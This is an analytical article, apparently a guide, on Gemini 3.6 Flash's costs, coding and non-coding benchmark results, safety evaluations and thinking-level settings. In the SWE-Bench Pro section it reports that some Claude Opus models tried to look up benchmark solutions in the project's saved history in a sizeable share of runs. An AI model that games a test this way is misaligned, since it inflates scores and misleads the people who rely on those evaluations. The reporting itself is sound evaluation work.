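Say an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, which adds $5. At a 49% success rate, the cost per solved task rises from about 90 cents to $11.11. When token prices double in January, it rises only to $12.02. Raising the success rate to 60% at the 2026 prices would lower the cost from $11.11 to $9.07. When people check the work, success rates usually matter much more than token prices, so a model that costs several times as much per token can still be cheaper per solved task.

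### Why the average bill fell by less than Google's figures suggest

Google's launch claims of 17% fewer output tokens and a lower output price together imply a 31% drop in spending on output. The new model uses 0.83 times as many output tokens, and each token costs 7.50/9.00 times as much, so spending on output is 0.83 × 7.50/9.00 = 0.69 times what it was.

Artificial Analysis measured a much smaller fall in the total. Its average cost per task on the Intelligence Index went from $0.59 to $0.50 at launch prices. It described this as a decrease of about 18%, but those figures give 15%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the unrounded costs would give a decrease of at most 17%. Artificial Analysis may have divided by the new cost instead of the old one, since 9 cents is 18% of 50 cents.

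The total fell by less than 31% because output is the smaller part of the bill. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the split in its launch article, but the token counts from the previous section allow an estimate:

| Estimated cost per task on the Intelligence Index | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (28,000 and 23,000 tokens) | $0.25 | $0.17 | −$0.08 |
| Input, new and cached | $0.34 | $0.33 | −$0.01 |
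| Total | $0.59 | $0.50 | −$0.09 |

Output made up about 43% of the older model's cost, close to the 42% in the May figures for running the whole Index. Nearly all of the saving came from output. Input spending hardly changed, but because the published numbers are rounded, it could have fallen by as much as 8% or risen by as much as 2%.

Google promised fewer steps and tool calls. The input price was the same for both models, so a large reduction in steps should have clearly lowered the input bill, unless caching had also become less effective. The input bill on the Index did not clearly fall. The estimate can't rule out a reduction in steps on the longest jobs, because the average also includes single questions.

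Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is a more extreme example. According to Artificial Analysis, it used 13,000 output tokens per task, down from its predecessor's 20,000, yet the cost per task rose from 4 cents to 9. Output cost about 3 cents per task on both models, so an estimate based only on output would have missed the increase. The input cost rose from roughly 1 cent to 6. Artificial Analysis attributed the increase to higher prices, but the input price rose by only a fifth, so most of the increase must have come from reading more input tokens or getting the cached discount on a smaller share of them.

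The August discount has saved Gemini 3.6 Flash customers more than the launch improvements did. It halves every token price, so the average Index task should now cost about 25 cents, 58% less than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. From 1 January, the average task should cost 50 cents again.

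## How to read its coding scores

Google's evidence that Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeds at more coding tasks than 3.5 Flash comes mainly from four tests. Google DeepMind's model card gives these scores for the two Flash models and three rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5:

| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gain in points | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
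|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | 49.7% | 63.9% | 14.2 | 47.6% | 43.2% | 66.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37% | 49% | 12 | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.1% | 58.7% | 3.6 | 62.7% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.2% | 78.0% | 1.8 | 84.7% | 83.3% | 80.4% |

The first two gains are large and the other two are small, even allowing for the smaller room for improvement when a model already scores 76%. The gap to a perfect score shrank by 28% on MLE-Bench and 19% on DeepSWE, but by only about 8% on each of the other two tests.

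### How DeepSWE works

DeepSWE tests whether an agent can make a substantial change to an existing software project. Datacurve commissioned the 113 tasks, often from programmers who maintain or regularly contribute to the projects. The tasks come from 91 active open-source projects with more than 500 stars on GitHub, according to AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), an account of a talk by Datacurve engineer James Shi. Most projects supply a single task, so a model can't do well just by knowing a few famous ones.

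The tasks cover five languages unevenly. *MemTrace* (2026), a paper about memory for coding agents, counts 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 in Go, 34 in Python and five each in JavaScript and Rust. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model codes in Rust and no evidence of how well it codes in Java or C++.

One task involves ABS, a small programming language. The central instruction, given in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to let programmers add a step when they select part of a list or a piece of text. In ABS, `value[2:8]` selects the items from position 2 up to position 8. After the change, `value[2:8:2]` should select every second item in that range. The agent has to find and change both the code that reads this notation and the code that carries it out, so that the feature works for lists and text without breaking the existing notation.

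The projects are public and only the tasks are new, although the same article describes the tasks as coming from private code. Datacurve didn't copy the tasks from changes that programmers had already made, so a model can't have memorized the solution from the project's history. In June, the company searched the original projects for code similar to its tasks and found none.

The instructions are short for the amount of code the tasks require. They average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, but Datacurve's own solutions average 668 lines of code, roughly five times as many as SWE-Bench Pro's. An agent's solution changes seven files on average.

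The agent works in a sealed-off copy of the project without internet access and saves its changes. After it finishes, the system applies those changes to a fresh copy and runs tests that the agent has never seen, according to the documentation in Datacurve's *DeepSWE*. The hand-written tests check what the software does. In the ABS task, for example, the agent can organize the new code however it likes as long as it outputs the right items.

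Each attempt either passes or fails. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an outside guide to the tasks, puts the median number of hidden tests at 38 per task, so one overlooked detail can make hours of otherwise good work fail. A small improvement in reliability can therefore raise the score a lot. Suppose a model has the same, independent chance of passing each of 38 tests. Raising that chance from 97.4% to 98.1% raises its chance of passing the whole task from 37% to 49%. Real test failures tend to come in groups, so this is only an illustration, but the 12-point gain doesn't necessarily mean that the new model can do new kinds of work.

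Every model on Datacurve's leaderboard runs in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. The main score, pass@1, is the share of attempts that pass across all four runs of each task. According to Epoch AI, an attempt that runs out of time or exceeds the input window counts as a failure.

Epoch AI's data export also includes pass@4, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in four attempts, which helps show whether retrying is worthwhile. If a model's pass@1 is 49%, its pass@4 would be 49% if it always solved the same tasks, and about 93% if it had a 49% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

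Shi acknowledged that DeepSWE has too few tasks about finding the cause of a bug or reorganizing existing code, which take up much of an engineer's time. Some tasks may also be faulty. A commenter on Hacker News looked at the task with the worst results in the original version and found that every model had failed all four attempts, apparently because the test environment couldn't connect to a web browser. The other tasks the commenter checked seemed legitimate.

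### How much of the DeepSWE gain is real

Datacurve's leaderboard lists Gemini 3.6 Flash at about 47%, plus or minus four points, and 3.5 Flash at 36%. Google's figure of 49% for 3.6 Flash is within that margin, so rerunning the same test could easily produce the two-point difference.

Gemini 3.6 Flash is almost certainly better than 3.5 Flash at these tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Datacurve's June results gave the older model a margin of error of two points. Combining that with the new model's four-point margin (√(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5) puts the gain at 11 points, give or take 4.5, so the data don't show whether it is closer to seven points or 15.

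These margins cover only how much the score varies from run to run on the same tasks, not the choice of tasks. Because there are only 113 tasks, a different set of the same kind could move a score of 47% by as much as nine points either way. A team therefore can't assume that the model will solve 47% of the team's own tasks, even if they look similar. The comparison between the two models is more dependable because both attempted the same tasks.

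The thinking level is a bigger source of uncertainty. In Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 54% at medium to 67% at the highest level, and Claude Opus 4.8's similarly went from 49% to 59%.

Google's 37% for Gemini 3.5 Flash matches Datacurve's June result at the medium level, and its 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro also matches Datacurve's, so Google probably took both scores from the leaderboard. It is unclear how Google ran 3.6 Flash. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which describes its methods for the previous model, doesn't cover DeepSWE. *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026), LLM Reference's later collection of published scores, reports that Google tested Gemini 4 Argon itself, using mini-SWE-agent and the highest thinking level, so it may have tested 3.6 Flash the same way.

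If Google did the same in July, it compared 3.6 Flash at high with 3.5 Flash at medium, and some of the 12 points came from the higher thinking level. Developers who stay on the default, medium, should then expect a score below 49%. This is a guess based on Google's later practice, but the thinking level affects other models enough that the guess is worth taking seriously.

The version of the test matters almost as much. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28% on the original DeepSWE. For version 1.1, Datacurve moved grading to a separate copy of the project, repaired outdated software dependencies and removed tests that passed or failed at random. The score for 3.5 Flash rose by nine points, the largest change among the ten configurations that Datacurve ran on both versions. The new model's 49% is 21 points higher than the 28% reported for 3.5 Flash in older articles, but nine of those points come from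 the changes to the test.

These results all come from running the model in mini-SWE-agent. Shi reported similar performance in the AI companies' own harnesses, but Datacurve had checked this on only ten SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A developer using the model in Antigravity or Cursor could get noticeably better or worse results.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its grading problems

SWE-Bench Pro also tests agents on changing existing software, but its tasks come from changes that programmers had already made to about 40 projects. On the public part of the test, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 3.6 points more than 3.5 Flash. For 3.5 Flash, Google ran the test itself, averaged five runs and used an internal version of the Antigravity harness. Averaging reduces chance variation, so the gain may well be real, but it is small.

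SWE-Bench Pro also separates models poorly. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the leading companies' models as clustered in a narrow band on it, and Google's table shows the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 54.2% and 3.5 Flash 55.1%, yet 3.5 Flash solves three times as many DeepSWE tasks. A small gain on SWE-Bench Pro can therefore come with a large difference on longer tasks.

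Datacurve blames the way SWE-Bench Pro collects and grades its tasks. The solutions are public, so they may have ended up in training data. Sometimes an agent can even find the answer in the project's saved history. Shi said that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do this in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. These figures include unsuccessful tries, and the talk doesn't give the number of runs behind each percentage. Gemini's low rate does suggest that this kind of cheating adds little to its scores.

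Grading errors are harder to judge. The SWE-Bench Pro tests sometimes require the same internal structure the original programmer chose. For example, a test may call a helper function by name, so an agent that solves the problem without that function fails. Datacurve used human experts and an AI judge to audit both benchmarks. According to Shi, they found that DeepSWE accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected fewer correct ones.

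According to AI Engineer's notes, Datacurve's later technical report presents the audit as a measure of how often the AI judge disagreed with the tests. This isn't the same as an error rate, because the judge can also be wrong. Datacurve also has an interest in the result, since it built the competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and sells training data for coding. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, so at least one independent tester preferred the newer benchmark, but that doesn't confirm the audit.

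The instructions in SWE-Bench Pro also tell agents that the tests are already taken care of. Shi said this discouraged even strong models from testing their own work. DeepSWE gives no instructions about testing. On that benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote tests in most of their attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro did so much less often. That may be one reason 3.1 Pro does so badly on DeepSWE. Shi gave no figure for 3.6 Flash, but explicitly asking it to write and run tests is a simple precaution.

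### Terminal-Bench and MLE-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well an agent completes tasks using a command line. DEV Community describes the work as opening files, running commands and debugging real software. Google reports scores of 78.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 76.2% for 3.5 Flash, both using the Terminus-2 harness.

The 1.8-point gain in Google's table is too small to rely on. The independent testing firm Vals AI (2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times on 3.6 Flash at the high thinking level and got 73.78%. That differs from Google's score for the same model by more than four points, over twice the gain. Older results also vary. DEV Community's article on the launch of 3.5 Flash lists Google's Pro model at 70.3%, while the July model card lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.8%.

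A score in the high 70s also makes the model look closer to mastering this kind of work than it is. 3.6 Flash scores 5.4% on the much harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, according to the next model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

MLE-Bench tests a narrower skill, building machine learning models. OpenAI created it from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The agent prepares the data, trains a model and submits its predictions. The usual score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal.

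Gemini 3.6 Flash made its largest coding gain on this test, the only one of the four on which it beats any of the three rivals. It scored about 16 points more than GPT-5.6 Luna and 21 more than Grok 4.5, and came within three points of Claude Sonnet 5. These scores are a good reason for a team that trains prediction models to try it.

MLE-Bench is less relevant to someone who builds websites or maintains business software. Its results also depend on how much time and computing power an agent gets, and Google's model card gives neither. Vals AI's launch results don't include the test, so the 14-point gain is based on Google's figures.

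### The comparison with rivals

Google's launch announcement compares Gemini 3.6 Flash only with earlier Gemini models. Two other parts of the launch, the model card and Google DeepMind's product page, include the three rivals in the table above, along with their prices.

GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all beat 3.6 Flash on DeepSWE, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. On DeepSWE, Luna leads by 18 points, far more than chance could explain. It also had lower input and output prices at launch. The five-point leads of Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are less certain. If their scores have margins of error of about four points, like Datacurve's figure for 3.6 Flash, another set of runs could remove most of that lead.

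Google may also have compared the models under different conditions. For the 3.5 Flash launch, it generally used other companies' self-reported scores, at the highest thinking level available. If it did so again, each rival ran at its slowest and most expensive setting, possibly in a harness chosen to suit it. Readers can't tell from the per-token prices in Google's table how much those scores cost to achieve.

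### What independent coding tests found

Datacurve's leaderboard supports a clear improvement over 3.5 Flash on long tasks. Vals AI found much smaller gains on other kinds of coding:

| Vals AI test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 75.49% | 77.45% | 1.96 |
| Vibe Code Bench (subset) | 54.71% | 57.88% | 3.17 |

SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bug fixes in Python projects, and Vibe Code Bench tests a model's ability to build web applications from scratch. Vals AI published the new model's scores and its gains over the older model, and subtracting the gains gives the older model's scores. Both results show an improvement, as Google's do, but Vals AI used only part of each test, and gains of two or three points could be due to chance.

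Gemini 3.6 Flash didn't clearly improve on 3.5 Flash in the overall Vals Index, which includes work outside coding. It scored 55.35%, 13th of 43 models, and finished "within 2.28 points" of 3.5 Flash. Vals AI doesn't state which was ahead. The wording suggests that the older model was, since Vals AI described the newer model's results on the two coding tests as gains but didn't do so here.

The new model's best result was in security. It came first, with 84.75%, on the part of Vals AI's CyberBench that tests the repair of real vulnerabilities in open-source software. This is consistent with its middling scores elsewhere, because repairing a known flaw is a smaller and better-defined job than most DeepSWE tasks. For a team that needs to fix many security flaws, this result matters more than the general coding scores.

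In Code Arena, people compare web pages or apps made by two models and vote for the better one, and the votes are turned into chess-style ratings. Google DeepMind's August model card lists Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1,538, Claude Sonnet 5 at 1,541 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at 1,523. On the standard chess scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, so voters barely preferred one of these models to another. Gemini 3.6 Flash does much better against Sonnet 5 here than on DeepSWE, SWE-Bench Pro or Terminal-Bench. However, voters judge only what they can see and try, and a page that looks good may still have code that is hard to maintain.

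### The claim of fewer unwanted edits

Google said in its announcement that Gemini 3.6 Flash makes fewer unwanted code edits and gets into fewer loops, "as seen in DeepSWE (49% vs. 37%)". An unwanted edit is one that nobody asked for, such as renaming a function or rewriting a file that already worked.

The DeepSWE score doesn't show whether Gemini 3.6 Flash makes fewer unwanted edits, because the benchmark's tests check only whether the software behaves correctly. Suppose two agents both add the ABS feature correctly by changing the same 60 lines, but one also needlessly rewrites 400 more. If the extra changes break nothing that the tests cover, both attempts pass. A higher pass rate could therefore come with fewer unwanted edits, the same number or more.

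The evidence for fewer loops is better, though still indirect. An agent that keeps repeating itself may run out of time or exceed its input window, and DeepSWE counts both as failures. Fewer loops would therefore raise the score and help explain the large fall in output tokens. Better code would also raise the score, so the pass rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two effects.

FrontierCode, a test in Google's August model card, sounds more relevant because the card describes it as a measure of production code quality. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 34.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42.7%. The card gives no score for 3.5 Flash, so these results don't show whether 3.6 Flash improved on it.

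Datacurve publishes the individual attempts behind its leaderboard, so readers can check Google's claim more directly. They could count how many files and lines each Flash model changed on the tasks that both solved. If 3.6 Flash consistently made smaller changes, that would be good evidence for the claim. A developer who still has old work from 3.5 Flash can make the same comparison on a few familiar tasks, and can also see whether any extra lines were useful.

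## What improved and what did not outside coding

Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 50 on the Intelligence Index at launch, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis found similar scores across the Index, except that the new model did better on office work and its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 41% to 38%.

These two changes nearly cancel out. Humanity's Last Exam made up 12% of the Index in July, so losing three points on it lowered the total by about 0.4. The office test made up 20%. If Artificial Analysis converted its ratings to percentages the way it now does for a similar test, AA-Briefcase, the gain raised the total by about 0.7, for a net increase of about a third of a point. A change that small can easily disappear in rounding, so an unchanged score doesn't rule out real differences on particular kinds of work.

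The score put 3.6 Flash one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published four days before 3.6 Flash launched, listed Grok 4.5 at 54 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

The drop was larger on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Google DeepMind listed 3.5 Flash at 72.1% in May. LLM Reference lists 3.6 Flash at 60.4%, the model's best published result. Both scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and are for its semi-private puzzles, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Google left ARC-AGI-2 out of the model card for 3.6 Flash.

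The model is still competitive on hard academic questions. On HLE-Verified, another version of Humanity's Last Exam, Google DeepMind lists 3.6 Flash at 51.2%, GPT-5.6 Terra at 51.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 31.0%. But 3.6 Flash may be worse than 3.5 Flash at difficult reasoning.

### Why the Index scores keep changing

Two revisions of the Index, not changes to the models, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 55 to 50 and later raised 3.6 Flash's score to 52.

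| Index version | Start date | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 55 | |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | 50 | 50 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August 2026 | | 52 |

For version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three agent tests with newer versions and raised the weight of agent work from 25% to 34%. For example, a harder customer-service test about banking replaced one about phone problems. Artificial Analysis also dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the best models' scores had become too close to tell the models apart. It doesn't break down the five-point fall for 3.5 Flash, but the harder tests are the most likely explanation.

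The August revision was much smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the banking test and switched to a newer AI model to grade answers on three others, including Humanity's Last Exam. Most models' scores changed by less than a point. Because published scores are rounded, the move from 50 to 52 could reflect an increase of just over one point.

In the table, only version 4.1 has scores for both Flash models. Comparing 3.6 Flash's August score of 52 with 3.5 Flash's July score of 50 would suggest a two-point improvement that Artificial Analysis did not find.

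Later scores are even less comparable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added tests of long office projects and long PDFs, and in October it removed Humanity's Last Exam and the office test on which 3.6 Flash had improved. Google DeepMind lists the much newer Gemini 4 Argon at 50 on version 5.0, the same score 3.6 Flash got in July on a very different set of tests. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* shows the date of its data for this reason.

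### Operating a computer

Google reported gains on four tests outside coding. Google DeepMind gives these results for July:

| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 78.4% | 83.0% | 72.6% | | 81.2% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, rating) | 1,349 | 1,421 | 1,584 | 1,535 | 1,607 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts), no tools | 84.2% | 85.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
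| CharXiv Reasoning (charts), with tools | 84.9% | 89.4% | | | 88.3% |
| MRCR v2 (recall), up to 128,000 tokens | 77.3% | 91.8% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 71.6% |
| MRCR v2 (recall), at 1 million tokens | 26.6% | 54.0% | | | |

OSWorld-Verified tests how well an agent carries out tasks in ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Google ran the test itself for 3.5 Flash, allowing up to 100 steps per task and averaging five runs. If it did the same for 3.6 Flash, the 4.6-point gain is probably real.

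The failure rate fell by about a fifth, from 21.6% to 17.0%. The improvement matters more when a job consists of several tasks in a row. If five tasks of this difficulty all have to succeed, and their results are independent, the chance of finishing the job rises from 30% to 39%, which is still too low to leave it unsupervised.

Computer use also became easier to set up. In May, Google listed it as unsupported on 3.5 Flash, but it is a built-in tool on 3.6 Flash, so developers no longer have to define the clicking and typing commands themselves.

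Gemini 3.6 Flash beat both rivals with a score on this test, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 5 was under two points. It did worse on newer, harder tests. In Google DeepMind's August results, it completed 33.8% of OSWorld-2.0, while GPT-5.6 Terra completed 50.2%. On Agents' Last Exam, which also involves desktop work, it passed 24.2% of tasks, behind Terra at 28.0% and Sonnet 5 at 33.3%.

### Office work

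GDPval-AA v2 has 220 tasks that require producing files such as reports or spreadsheets. A panel of AI models picks the better of two systems' files for the same task, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into chess-style ratings. Google's figures match the ones Artificial Analysis published, so this gain was measured by an outside tester.

On the standard chess rating scale, the 72-point gain means the judges would prefer the new model's work to the old model's about 60% of the time. The improvement is modest, and all three rivals in the table still score higher. The judges would choose 3.6 Flash over Claude Sonnet 5 only about a quarter of the time.

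Artificial Analysis set human experts' work at 1,000 when it introduced version 2, so a rating of 1,421 would mean beating the experts in about 92% of comparisons. However, AI models judge the comparisons, and an employer who has to use the files might disagree with them. The 1,656 rating for 3.5 Flash in articles from May is on the old scale, so comparing it with the new model's 1,421 would make an improvement look like a steep decline.

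Results on other office tests are mixed. On AutomationBench, which tests agents on company workflows, 3.6 Flash scored 17.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 10.7% but behind GPT-5.6 Terra at 23.6%. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, it scored 85.1%, almost the same as Terra and five points behind Sonnet 5. Google also cites two customers, Hebbia and Harvey, who found the model particularly good at reading documents, analyzing charts and drafting reports. Google chose which customers to cite, so their reports are weaker evidence than the tests.

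### Reading charts and long documents

CharXiv Reasoning is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. 3.6 Flash scored one point higher than the older model without tools and 4.5 points higher with them. Tools raised the older model's score by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the new one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better use of tools, and a developer who sends the model a chart image without giving it tools will probably notice little difference.

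Sonnet 5 depends on tools even more. It trails 3.6 Flash by eight points without them and by one point with them.

The largest gains were in recall from long inputs, as measured by MRCR v2. This test gives the model a long conversation with many similar requests and answers. In the version Google used, eight of the requests are the same, for example all asking for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the third.

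The two MRCR scores cover different input lengths. According to Google's description of its methods for 3.5 Flash, the 128,000-token score is cumulative, so it includes shorter, easier inputs. The other covers only inputs of about 1 million tokens, where 3.6 Flash scored twice as high as 3.5 Flash but still only 54%. A company that needs an exact clause from a huge file should search for the relevant part first and send the model only that.

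The rivals' MRCR scores are uncertain. Google DeepMind listed Claude Sonnet 5 at 71.6% in July and 81.5% in August on what appears to be the same test, and it doesn't explain the change. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR v2 scores from different sources, since companies use different reasoning settings. Even at 81.5%, Sonnet 5 would trail 3.6 Flash by ten points, but GPT-5.6 Terra, which appears only in the August results, scored higher than 3.6 Flash, at 93.5%. The rivals' entries at 1 million tokens are blank because Google published no scores for them at that length.

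A model with good recall may still do poor work with documents. Artificial Analysis didn't report a notable change on the Index's separate test of reasoning over long texts. GDP.pdf sets 100 professional tasks based on long PDFs. Each task has about 13 requirements on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash got credit for 22.0% of tasks, compared with 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 24.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 16.0% for Muse Spark 1.2.

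Long video is a clearer strength. On LVBench, 3.6 Flash scored 84.2%, ahead of Terra at 78.9% and Sonnet 5 at 68.5%.

### Visual design and recent knowledge

Google says in its developer documentation that 3.6 Flash is better at writing working code for user interfaces, but that human evaluators preferred the layout and styling of earlier models. It doesn't name those models or say how large the preference was. Google recommends giving the model explicit design guidelines. Someone who asks only for "a nice landing page" is more likely to be disappointed than a team that includes its existing style guide in the instructions.

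The stated knowledge cutoff of March 2026 may also overstate what the model knows. *Gemini 3.8 Flash Tested* (Ezz, 2026) describes a July test in which 3.6 Flash, without web access, was asked for the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. The model answered that none of them existed, while giving its own cutoff as March 2026. Ezz, who runs an AI agency, ran the test only once.

This answer is consistent with a March cutoff, since Claude Fable 5 came out in June and the other two in July. The mistake was to deny that they existed instead of allowing for newer releases. Ezz notes, however, that the model hedged and didn't invent any prices.

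Google's own documents contain better evidence of a knowledge gap. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the basis for 3.6 Flash, has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Google DeepMind's July model card for the smaller model, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, at first gave a cutoff of March 2026 without qualification. Google DeepMind later added that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, "in line with the Gemini 3 Model Family". The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google built on 3.6 Flash, has the same warning. The card for 3.6 Flash doesn't, but the gap very likely affects that model too.

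Developers should therefore treat March 2026 as the latest date the model's training data might cover. For prices, software versions or anything else that changes quickly, the model needs web search or current documents in the prompt.

### Safety tests

Google DeepMind compared the two Flash models on automated safety tests. Policy violations fell by 1.35 percentage points on text prompts and by 5.45 points on a multilingual test, but didn't change on prompts with images. Unjustified refusals, in which the model turns down a borderline but acceptable request, rose by 0.25 points.

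The tone of refusals got slightly worse, dropping 3.31 points. Google said this didn't affect the model's overall safety, but users might still notice it, for instance if a refusal sounds more like a lecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reported an 8.9-point gain in tone for the previous model, but Google changes these tests between releases and advises against comparing results across cards.

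The card gives only the changes, not the rates themselves, so a fall of 5.45 points could mean going from 6% to almost nothing or from 30% to about 25%. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. A separate team of specialists tried to provoke harmful answers by hand and found no egregious problems. The model met Google's launch requirements for child safety.

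Google also strengthened the safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said these make 3.6 Flash "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), but published no figures for this.

### The assessment of severe risks

Google has a separate process, the Frontier Safety Framework, for risks of severe harm. It uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines as levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to prevent it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* covers the weapons and cyber risks above, as well as harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

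Google didn't run the full assessment on Gemini 3.6 Flash. It had already tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, and found that the model reached none of the critical levels. Google concluded that 3.6 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in the relevant areas compared with 3.1 Pro, so it was unlikely to reach those levels either.

That argument assumes that 3.6 Flash isn't much more capable than 3.1 Pro in those areas, an assumption that is least convincing for AI research. On MLE-Bench, 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro's 42.6% by 21 points, and it solved four times as many DeepSWE tasks. Neither test measures whether a model can carry out research on its own, and 3.1 Pro may have been far below the critical level. But Google doesn't publish the comparison behind its conclusion, so outsiders can't check it. The evidence on 3.1 Pro is also thin. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* complains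 that Google gave only a quick summary of the tests behind it.

Google did extra testing of Gemini 3.6 Flash for cyber risk and found it below the critical level. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level and considers the safety margin acceptable if a model stays under that threshold. It couldn't rely on that margin for cyber risk because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, as ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* notes. The 3.6 Flash model card doesn't state whether 3.6 Flash also reached it.

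Three weeks later, Google did run the full assessment on Gemini 3.7 Flash. That model reached the alert thresholds for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but none of the critical levels. Because 3.7 Flash is built on 3.6 Flash and is more capable, this result is probably stronger evidence that 3.6 Flash was also below the critical levels than the comparison with 3.1 Pro is.

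## How to set it up, move an application to it and test the result

To move an application to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the developer changes the model name in its requests to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Some applications have moved without that change, because Google now redirects Gemini API requests for 3.5 Flash to the new model. Either way, the developer should choose a thinking level and check for settings that no longer work.

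### Choosing a thinking level

Developers use the `thinking_level` setting to change the thinking level from the default, medium. It replaces `thinking_budget`, which took a number of tokens. A request that includes both returns an error.

The table below combines Google's advice for 3.5 Flash, which has the same thinking levels and default level as 3.6 Flash, with a cost test from the day 3.6 Flash came out. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash Thinking Levels*, Jacey (2026) ran nine tasks three times at each level. The tasks involved extracting data from documents, calling tools over several steps, and finding and fixing bugs. Jacey works for EvoLink, which sells access to these models.

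| Thinking level | Google's suggested uses | Thinking tokens, all nine tasks | Cost, all nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Chat, quick facts, simple tool calls | 0 | $0.016 |
| Low | Shorter coding and agent jobs, analysis, writing | 1,095 | $0.023 |
| Medium | Most work, including complex coding and agent jobs | 5,944 | $0.060 |
| High | Hard math and reasoning, the most difficult coding and agent jobs | 6,679 | $0.065 |

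These costs are at launch prices and are half as much until 31 December. The visible answers came to about 1,100 tokens at every level, so thinking tokens accounted for nearly all of the difference in cost. The model got all nine tasks right at every level, but medium cost 3.8 times as much as minimal. All the inputs were under about 4,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how the levels compare on long documents.

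At the low setting, the model used no thinking tokens on the extraction tasks and 100 to 440 on each of the others. Low is therefore a sensible setting to try for an application that handles both simple and harder requests.

Jacey also wrote 20 harder tasks, and the model solved 17 of them at minimal on all three attempts. Jacey chose three tasks for further testing because the weakest setup failed them and the strongest passed. All three required the agent to deal with a surprise, such as a service that temporarily refused a request. In 15 attempts at each level, the model succeeded twice at minimal, ten times at low, ten times at medium and eight times at high. Because of how the tasks were chosen, minimal probably does better on a typical hard task. The difference between ten and eight could easily be chance.

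A much broader test suggests that the higher levels do help. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 51 on the Intelligence Index at low, 53 at medium and 56 at high. If 3.6 Flash is similar, it would score a few points lower at medium than at high. Jacey also reports that Google's DeepSWE comparison did use different levels, as suspected, with 3.6 Flash at high and 3.5 Flash at medium.

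Higher levels also lead to more tool calls. If an agent makes too many, Google suggests lowering the level first and then adding an instruction that limits the number of calls.

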